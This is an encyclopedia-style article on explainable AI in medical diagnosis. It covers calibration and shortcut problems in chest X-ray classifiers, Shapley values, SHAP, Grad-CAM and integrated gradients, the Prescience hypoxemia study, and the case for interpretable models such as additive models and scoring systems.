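# Explainable AI in medical diagnosis and the laboratories that study it

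## AI diagnostic tools and what it means to explain them

Explainable AI in medical diagnosis is research into methods that let people understand how a diagnostic computer system arrives at its output. These systems analyze scans, skin photographs and patient records, and they return the name of a disease, a probability or an alarm. Many don't explain their output, although physicians are morally and legally responsible for how they use it. Researchers have tried to provide explanations since the 1970s. They disagree about what kind of explanation a clinician can use, and some doubt that clinicians need one. Explainability laboratories, such as the Explainable AI for Health Lab and the AIMS Lab, work on making models understandable or test whether that helps.

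### Three kinds of tool

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each disease it covers. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes one for chest X-rays. CheXNet is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of written rules. To train it to detect pneumonia, the researchers ran 98,637 labelled X-rays through the network in small batches. After each batch, the software adjusted the parameters to bring the output closer to the labels. The trained network puts a new X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, through 121 layers of arithmetic and returns one number between 0 and 1. It also produces a heat map, which colours the regions of the X-ray that most affected the result.

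A risk model works on the patient's record. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, supplies one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, is a penalized logistic regression on demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data. A logistic regression is a weighted sum:

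log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated risk, each x is an entry in the record, and each b is the weight for that entry. "Penalized" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small so that chance patterns in the data do not inflate them. Other risk models are neural networks.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and many current ones also accept images. A clinician can type in a patient's history, attach an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and receive a paragraph giving a diagnosis and some alternatives. If the model also writes out step-by-step reasoning, that text is called a chain-of-thought explanation. It reads much like a colleague's reasoning, but the written steps may not match the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

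### A chest X-ray scored at 0.87

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with a cough. The hospital runs a classifier like CheXNet, which gives his chest X-ray a score of 0.87 for pneumonia, a diagnosis his physician had not suspected. What the physician has learned from this score is less clear than it looks.

The score refers to a label, and the labels in CheXNet's training data came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for diseases. The network's task was in effect to predict what such a report would contain. Rajpurkar and colleagues also gave it no patient history. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a diagnosis of pneumonia requires both a positive film and the clinical features that go with it. Without information about those features, a score of 0.87 can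 at best describe the film.

Nor does 0.87 have to mean a probability of 87%. Pneumonia was rare in the collection that Rajpurkar and colleagues used: Zech and colleagues count 1,353 positive films among 112,120, or 1.2%. A network can be right nearly every time on such data by always answering "no". To prevent this, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained theirs to minimise a weighted error:

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

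The label y is 1 for a pneumonia film and 0 for any other, and p is the network's output. The weight w₊ is the share of negative films in the training set and w₋ the share of positive ones, so an error on one pneumonia film adds as much to L as the same error on about 82 other films. A network that minimised L perfectly would therefore put the odds of pneumonia 82 times too high. An output of 0.87 corresponds to odds of 6.7 to 1, and dividing by 82 gives odds of 0.08 to 1, a probability of about 8%. Real networks do not fit their training objective perfectly, and developers can rescale the output afterwards, so this figure is only a guide to how large the distortion can be. Such distortion is a failure of calibration, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain by example in *Calibration*: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the disease.

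Calibration can also fail when a model is used in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model from a setting where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is rarer. Zech and colleagues, who rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on films from several hospital systems, worked with sites whose pneumonia rates differed greatly. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, partly because the Mount Sinai labels included cases where a radiologist had raised pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 95% of the pneumonia films. With these thresholds, 48% of the alarms from a model trained at Mount Sinai were correct there, but only 1.4% were correct at the NIH.

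The score also doesn't show what in the film produced it. When Zech and colleagues trained a model on pooled films from both hospitals, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those hospitals. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On films from Indiana University's network, which were not used in training, the AUC fell to 0.815. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital from the film more than 99.9% of the time at either site. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

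To test whether such clues accounted for the scores, the researchers assembled training groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their films and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia films, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model relied on such clues.

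A shortcut is a feature, like the token, that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times that its developers did not use. It matters for risk models too. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 in outside studies. The second version did better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, although a low share of its alarms were correct.

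An explanation in the usual sense could fill only one of these gaps, by identifying what in the film affected the score. It could not show how common pneumonia is at this hospital or how well scores there match outcomes, because those are facts about populations and can't be found in a single film.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) put a similar scenario to ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. A model flags a patient as high-risk when the clinician had seen no cause for alarm. The clinicians wanted to know which features the score was based on, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. They also asked how certain the model was and where it was likely to fall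 short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it underperformed. They liked the idea of seeing similar past patients when working out a diagnosis, but not in the rush of intensive or emergency care. The interviews covered only what a small group, already familiar with such tools, expected of an imaginary system, and they cannot show whether a list of features would improve the clinicians' decisions.

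A developer looks for faults across thousands of cases. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from those of its inpatient wards without a single error. They later found the reason by going through films by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were archived with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so recognising the department was another possible shortcut for predicting it.

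Regulators have to judge whether people can supervise a tool safely, so the European Union's AI Act requires transparency that makes human oversight possible, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. Patients care more about what the output means for their health and treatment. According to *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, both patients and doctors want to understand the risks and benefits of using the tool. Researchers have mostly written for one another. Every study included in the systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* aimed its explanations at technical readers.

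### Explanations, trust and reliance

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Examples include heat maps over X-rays and Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. An interpretable model needs no separate method because a person can follow its calculation directly. The standard example is a logistic regression with few variables. Usage of "explainability" varies, and Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, applies it to both post-hoc explanations and interpretable models.

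A model can be simple enough to read and still be kept secret. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, is a weighted sum, but it is proprietary. Hildt uses the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by secrecy, by the reader's lack of technical training, and by the model's complexity. Explanation methods address complexity, but secrecy has to be addressed through disclosure.

Explanations also differ in scope. The weights of a logistic regression describe the whole model, while a weight multiplied by a patient's laboratory value shows how much that value contributed to the prediction for that patient. The emergency physician needs an explanation of the model's output for one film, but the developer needs an explanation that holds across films.

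Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what drove the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a clinician. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A heat map that colours the left lower lung, where the physician can see a cloudy patch, is plausible even if the score depended on something else. If the score came from the metal token, a faithful heat map would highlight the corner of the film, which would look absurd, but the physician should know what it shows.

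Trust also differs from reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. Such answers do not show how the respondents would act on an alarm. Hildt describes a Copenhagen trial that did observe behaviour, in which a model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. The model was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt suspects this was partly because the model gave no reasons for its alerts. It also raised many false alarms, and nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded it.

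The opposite failure is over-reliance, or automation bias, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. An explanation that raises trust in good and bad advice alike does not make reliance more appropriate.

Researchers measure such effects with reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose the same cases with and without a tool. CheXNet became known for a different kind of test. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the network with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442. None of the radiologists used the network, so the result doesn't show whether it would have made any of them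 more accurate.

### From MYCIN to four views

People wanted medical programs to give reasons long before those programs used neural networks. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised on severe bacterial infections by chaining together if-then rules from experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the user types WHY. The program then displays the rule it is trying to apply, under which an infection from outside the hospital, together with the organism's already established stain, shape and use of oxygen, would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. If the user types HOW about one of those established facts, the program shows the rule behind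 it or a reminder that the user supplied it. MYCIN could answer these questions because it reached its conclusions by applying the rules, which a translator turned into English. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the feature grew out of a debugging command. In a later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations first among the requirements for a consultation program. MYCIN could not explain the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises, because the rules did not include them. Neural networks don't have such rules to display, and printing the 6,963,081 parameters of the one that Zech and colleagues used would not explain its output.

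Researchers now hold four views on how to make up for that loss. Some would keep the trained model as it is and explain its outputs with post-hoc methods. Others would build an interpretable model from the start, whose calculation is itself the explanation. A newer proposal is to have a language model give its reasons in words, as a consultant would. Still others would test the model thoroughly on the kinds of patients it will be used on and leave it unexplained.

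## Explaining a model after it is trained

Researchers who favour post-hoc explanation argue that a hospital should use the most accurate model available and explain each output with a separate method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that on large datasets the most accurate models are often too complex for even experts to interpret. A hospital that accepts only interpretable models may therefore use a less accurate one than it could, exposing its patients to more missed diagnoses and false alarms.

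*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to draw heat maps for trained image classifiers without altering them. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, required developers to rebuild and retrain the network. In the paper's comparison on everyday photographs, the rebuilt network misclassified 33.4% of images and the original misclassified 30.4%.

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) also argue, in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, that explaining a prediction can help clinicians act on it. An anaesthesiologist who learns that a patient's blood oxygen is likely to drop can do more if the display also shows shallow breaths as the main contributor, because she can correct those at the ventilator. Engineers can also improve the model later without changing the display. How much accuracy a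 complex model adds varies, however, even in these researchers' own data. Their complex model clearly beat a penalized logistic regression when both learned from about 8 million moments during surgery, but was only slightly better when they learned from about 42,000 procedures.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it changed the model's output. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among its contributors.

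Suppose a pneumonia risk model uses only two findings, fever and low oxygen. It predicts a baseline risk of 10% with neither finding, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low oxygen alone, and 60% with both. For a patient with both, Shapley values divide the 50-point rise between the findings by averaging what each adds over the two orders in which they can enter the calculation. Fever adds 10 points if it enters first (from 10% to 20%) and 30 if it enters second (from 30% to 60%), so its Shapley value is 20 points. Low oxygen adds 20 points if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so its value is 30 points. The two values sum to the 50-point rise.

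For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when feature i is added to S. With two features, each order has a share of one half, as in the example.

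The main argument for this formula is that it is unique. Lundberg and Lee show that, among all methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must add up to the output, and a missing feature must get no credit. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

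Even under these conditions, the numbers are not easy to interpret. On their own, fever and low oxygen add 10 and 20 points, which would bring the risk to 40%. The remaining 20 points arise only when the two findings occur together, and the formula splits them equally, though the resulting numbers do not show this. If the fever were absent, the output would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, rather than by the 20 points attributed to fever. This is a change in the model's output, not in the patient's health, since a drug that lowers the fever does not cure the pneumonia.

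### How SHAP copes with many features

The formula is hard to apply to a real risk model for two reasons. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. Most models also require a value for every input, which rules out simply omitting a feature.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for estimating the values anyway. To simulate a missing feature, the software can fill the gap with values from other patients in the training data, run the model on each, and average the outputs. To avoid running every combination, it takes a sample. The version called Kernel SHAP then fits a weighted sum to the sampled outputs, in which each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing. Lundberg and Lee worked out how much each combination must count in the fit:

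weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values, or estimates of them if the software has run only some of the combinations. Combinations with very few or nearly all features get the most weight. With 15 features, a combination of one gets about 1,700 times as much weight as a combination of seven.

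An older method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a weighted sum around a single case, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, so its credits need not add up to the model's output. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warn that LIME can explain the same patient differently depending on which samples it draws.

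Shapley values are easier to calculate for some models. In a weighted sum with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For a logistic regression such as Epic's first sepsis model, anyone with the weights and averages could calculate these contributions to the log-odds by hand. A variant called TreeSHAP quickly calculates Shapley values for models made of decision trees, which are common in hospital risk prediction.

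### Baselines and correlated features

A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to a patient's score relative to a baseline, which the person computing the value chooses. Suppose a score rises by 2 points for each percentage point that oxygen saturation falls, and a patient's saturation is 90%. Compared with healthy adults at 97%, the patient's low oxygen contributes 14 points. Compared with patients on a lung ward who average 92%, it contributes 4, even though the patient and the model are the same.

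Developers commonly use zero, the mean or the median as the baseline, according to *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025). Zero would be a poor choice for blood oxygen, because the explanation would compare the patient with someone who has no oxygen in the blood. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cautions that the baseline strongly affects the result and that the reasons for choosing one can be unclear. A clinician therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret the number, much as she needs a reference range to interpret a laboratory value.

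Medical measurements are often correlated, which causes a deeper problem. Suppose a model uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but ignores eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. Suppose also that each value can be calculated exactly from the other. If the model's average output is 10% and a patient's creatinine raises it to 30%, the problem is deciding how much of the 20-point increase to attribute to eGFR.

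*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two answers. Interventional Shapley values measure how the output changes when someone changes a feature and holds the others fixed. Changing eGFR has no effect on this model's output, so creatinine gets all 20 points. Conditional Shapley values measure how the expected output changes when someone learns a feature's value. The expected output is 30% after learning either value, and learning the other doesn't change it, so each feature gets 10 points.

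Specialists disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. According to that paper, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for nearly every purpose, because conditional ones conflate association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that computing interventional values involves running the model on cases that never occur, which can produce implausibly large credits. In medicine, such a case might be a patient whose mean blood pressure is higher than the peak pressure. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional values, but their main estimation methods treat the features as independent, which in effect gives interventional values.

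Interventional values seem better for a developer looking for a model's shortcuts, because conditional values can give credit to a hospital marker that the model never uses. Both kinds of value can mislead a clinician. Wang and colleagues warn that when a model uses two overlapping measurements, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, SHAP may divide the credit between them arbitrarily, so a small value for one of them is not evidence that it is unimportant to the patient.

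### Grad-CAM, step by step

SHAP suits records with named entries, but a single pixel has no clinical meaning, so explanations of image classifiers usually take the form of heat maps. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) builds a heat map from values computed inside the network. CheXNet and similar classifiers contain convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns learned in training. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grids have 14 by 14 cells.

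To explain a pneumonia score y, the software first computes the gradient of y for every cell of every map, meaning how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. A positive weight means that, on this film, more of pattern k would raise the pneumonia score. Next, the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

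L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, it enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the film and lays it over the image as colour. Suppose there were only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A cell with the values 4 and 2 would get 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and appear warm. A cell with the values 0 and 3 would get −0.9, which is set to zero, so it would stay blank.

The calculation starts from the score for one class, so each class gets its own map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues' map for "cat" covered only the cat, and their map for "dog" covered only the dog. Older gradient methods had produced nearly the same picture for both. A physician could likewise get separate maps for pneumonia and an enlarged heart from an X-ray classifier.

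Such a map shows where the network found something that raised the score, but not what it found. The weighted sum merges all the patterns at a location into one number, which could be the same for cloudy lung tissue, the edge of a rib or a wire lying across the chest. The grid is also coarse. With 14 cells across a film 40 cm wide, each cell is nearly 3 cm wide. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a highlighted patch over a cat leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiplied the map by a finer gradient image, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears. This helps when the decisive feature has a visible outline, but less when the question is whether a region's brightness, texture or size mattered.

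In a skin photograph, the mole is usually in the middle, so a heat map that highlights it adds nothing to what a dermatologist already assumed. Su-In Lee, who developed SHAP with Lundberg, runs the AIMS Lab at the University of Washington, which has examined several skin-cancer classifiers. In *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*, Lee reports that heat maps often do not work for this task and that explanations have to go beyond location. Her group turned to counterfactual images, altered versions of a photograph that change the model's answer.

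Grad-CAM also discards information when it replaces negative totals with zero. Clear lung bases should lower a score for COVID-19, but if they do, Grad-CAM leaves them blank, just like a region that had no effect. Researchers also dispute whether the warm regions drove the score, and they test this by altering the image or the network.

### Integrated gradients and similar cases

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which can mislead once a score has levelled off. If a photograph of the retina already shows enough damage to put the score near its maximum, making one lesion slightly fainter changes almost nothing, and the gradient there is close to zero even though the lesion mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this with integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline, typically a black image, brightens it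 in small steps until it becomes the real one, and accumulates each pixel's gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. The researchers tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In their example, the attributions fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside.

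With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the X-ray has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and receives no credit. Air looks black on a standard chest X-ray, so the method would give little weight to the dark band of air beside a collapsed lung, even though that band is a sign of the collapse.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and both are 0 at the baseline. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they favour their own method for images because it needs far fewer runs of the network.

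Another method retrieves similar cases from earlier patients and shows them to the clinician. A late layer of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the stored images with the closest lists and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. Physicians can judge these cases with skills they already have, and the clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed liked the idea when there was time to look. However, clinicians can't tell from the retrieved cases what made them similar. Two films might match because both show pneumonia in the same lobe or because both came from the same hospital's scanner. A related technique, influence functions, estimates how the output would have changed if a particular training image had been left out, which ties the examples more closely to how the model reached its answer.

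### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues brought SHAP into medicine with a system called Prescience, which predicts hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, in patients under general anaesthesia. According to the University of Washington, where most of the work took place, the project began with meetings at which anaesthesiologists said they wanted to know why a model made its prediction. The study appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018.

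The researchers used records from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. One model estimated before surgery whether the patient's oxygen saturation would fall to 92% or lower at any point during the operation. Another estimated the risk for the next five minutes from 3,905 features, including vital signs, drug doses and ventilator readings. Both models added up the outputs of more than a thousand small decision trees.

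The researchers could not compute exact Shapley values for so many features, so they grouped the features by the series of readings they came from. All the running averages and variances of oxygen saturation, for example, shared one credit. They also filled gaps with values from 20 typical cases instead of the whole dataset, and obtained stable Shapley values in under five seconds. They calculated the credits in log-odds, the scale of a logistic regression, where adding contributions multiplies the odds. In one display, a normal pulse multiplied the odds of hypoxemia by 0.75, small breaths by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors by 1.2. Together these raised the odds to 2.4 times their usual level.

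For the test, five anaesthesiologists looked at replayed records and estimated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each had Prescience's risk and explanation for about half the cases and only the patient data for the rest. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC:

| Task | Anaesthesiologists alone | Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
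| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly made the anaesthesiologists more accurate, but the study can't show that its explanations did so. No anaesthesiologist saw the risk estimate without the explanation, and one who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would also have improved. Copying it exactly would have worked better, since Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the anaesthesiologists departed from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. A literature search by Wang and colleagues that ran to March 2026 still found no prospective trial that compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery.

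The test also differed from clinical practice. The researchers selected cases so that about half the preoperative cases and a third of the moments during surgery led to hypoxemia. They chose moments during surgery that were hard to predict, when saturation had been steady for ten minutes. Their widely repeated estimate that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States is based on the assumption that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with its help. The university said in its announcement that the system was not yet ready for operating rooms.

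The attributions showed the developers that the model's predictions before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. Lundberg and colleagues were not surprised, because one was a major trauma centre whose patients were more prone to low oxygen. Zech and colleagues had found X-ray models relying on the same kind of difference between hospitals. SHAP can show that a model relies on the hospital, but people have to decide whether that reliance is sound, and it might not be at a third hospital.

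### Which methods researchers use now

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. Grad-CAM was the most common method, appearing in 20 studies. SHAP appeared in 9, and LIME and integrated gradients in 6 each. Overall, 37 studies used some form of feature attribution and 11 used explanations by example. Most of those 11 used counterfactual images, influence functions or prototypes, and the review's list of 33 methods does not include plain retrieval of similar cases. These counts cover research that involved clinicians and may not match what hospitals have installed.

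The evidence for patient records is narrower but points to SHAP as the main method. Wang and colleagues call it the dominant method in anaesthesia, where researchers apply it to predictions of low blood pressure, lung complications and nausea after surgery. Researchers in that field use Grad-CAM mainly on ultrasound images and on facial photographs that help predict a difficult airway. The review is a selective survey and doesn't count methods across medicine. It also found that most models that predict delirium after surgery come with no explanation analysis.

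## Building diagnostic models that clinicians can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Her main argument is that if an explanation matched the model's calculation completely, it would itself be a model that people can understand, so the hospital could use it and discard the original. Any explanation that falls short of a complete match is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a clinician can't tell which group her patient belongs to.

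An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model used. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS's scores partly from race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could have approximated the scores from race even if COMPAS never used it. An explanation of a kidney model could be wrong in the same way if it named eGFR when the model used only creatinine.

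The dilemma is strongest against methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler substitute to the model. A Shapley value instead measures how the model's output changes over a defined set of comparisons, and it can be exactly right without letting anyone reproduce the model. Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too strong, but her complaint that they leave too much out applies more widely. She shows two heat maps of a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She would prefer to call such outputs summaries or trends. Researchers still dispute whether a partial account is good enough for a decision about a patient, and whether a model that people can read in full would be less accurate.

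Rudin also gives practical reasons for using models that people can read. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider that separately. Similarly, a physician who knows that a patient has just had chemotherapy needs to know whether the risk score already includes it. Short models also reduce data-entry errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

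She gives no general definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the kind of data. For patient records, it usually means a model with few terms, but images need a different definition.

### Additive models and the asthma finding

A logistic regression gives each entry in the record a fixed weight, so every extra degree of temperature changes the log-odds by the same amount. Many measurements don't behave like that, and a very low temperature can be as bad a sign as a very high one. An additive model replaces each weighted entry with a curve:

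log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The software learns the shape of each curve from the data, and anyone can view the whole model as a set of graphs. To work out a patient's risk, a clinician reads the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights and converts the total to a probability.

Some findings raise a patient's risk more in combination than their separate effects would predict. In the earlier example of Shapley values, fever alone doubled a risk of 10%, low oxygen alone tripled it, and the two together raised it to 60%. A purely additive model would multiply the odds by 2.25 for fever and by 3.9 for low oxygen, giving a risk of 49% for a patient with both. To reach 60%, it needs a term for the pair that multiplies the odds by a further 1.56. Shapley values divide this joint effect between the two findings, while the additive model keeps it as a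 separate term, which developers can draw as a coloured grid.

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who worked on the project, reports that neural networks were the most accurate of the many kinds of model the team compared (Caruana, 2017). A model that learned if-then rules was less accurate but easy to read. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

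The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk, so they probably sent patients with asthma straight into hospital, and some into intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. The extra care lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

The rule was correct about patients who had received the usual care, but the hospital wanted to use the model to decide who would receive that care. If the model labelled patients with asthma as low-risk and the hospital sent them home, they would lose the treatment that had protected them. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and learning the asthma pattern would have made the model's predictions more accurate.

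The team found the asthma pattern in the rule-based model. Nobody could read the neural network, so they had to assume that it had learned the pattern too, possibly along with others that the rules had not revealed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it.

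Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid that sacrifice in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used additive models with pairwise terms to predict pneumonia risk and hospital readmission, and reported accuracy comparable to the best methods available. The pneumonia model again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana adds that a history of chest pain or heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk. He also warns that sudden jumps in a curve at round numbers nearly always come from human habits or policies. He considers the model suitable for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

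A developer can easily flatten the asthma curve to zero, but zero is not the true effect of untreated asthma either, and the records contain few untreated patients from whom to learn that effect. Other entries associated with asthma, such as an obstructed airway, may still lower the score. Someone also has to notice the fault. The asthma rule would surprise even a person with no medical training, but doctors could miss a false pattern that fits their expectations, even on a legible graph.

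### Evolving a short formula

A clinician can check an additive model with forty curves one graph at a time, but she can't keep it in her head. At the bedside, medicine has long relied on scoring systems, in which a few findings each add or subtract some points. Physicians have put together hundreds of these by hand. Rudin argues that software should search for them directly, by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

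The number λ is the penalty for each term in the model. If it is 0.01, the search will add another term only if that term reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve because there are so many possible combinations, but Rudin reports that newer algorithms can solve many of them within minutes. One of her medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding terms before he used one of these algorithms.

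A scoring system is always a sum of points, whereas symbolic regression does not fix the form of the formula in advance. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines it as a search for both the structure of a formula and its constants, using a chosen set of operations such as addition, division and logarithms. The usual search method is genetic programming, which imitates evolution by starting with random formulas, recombining and altering them, and keeping the ones that fit the data best.

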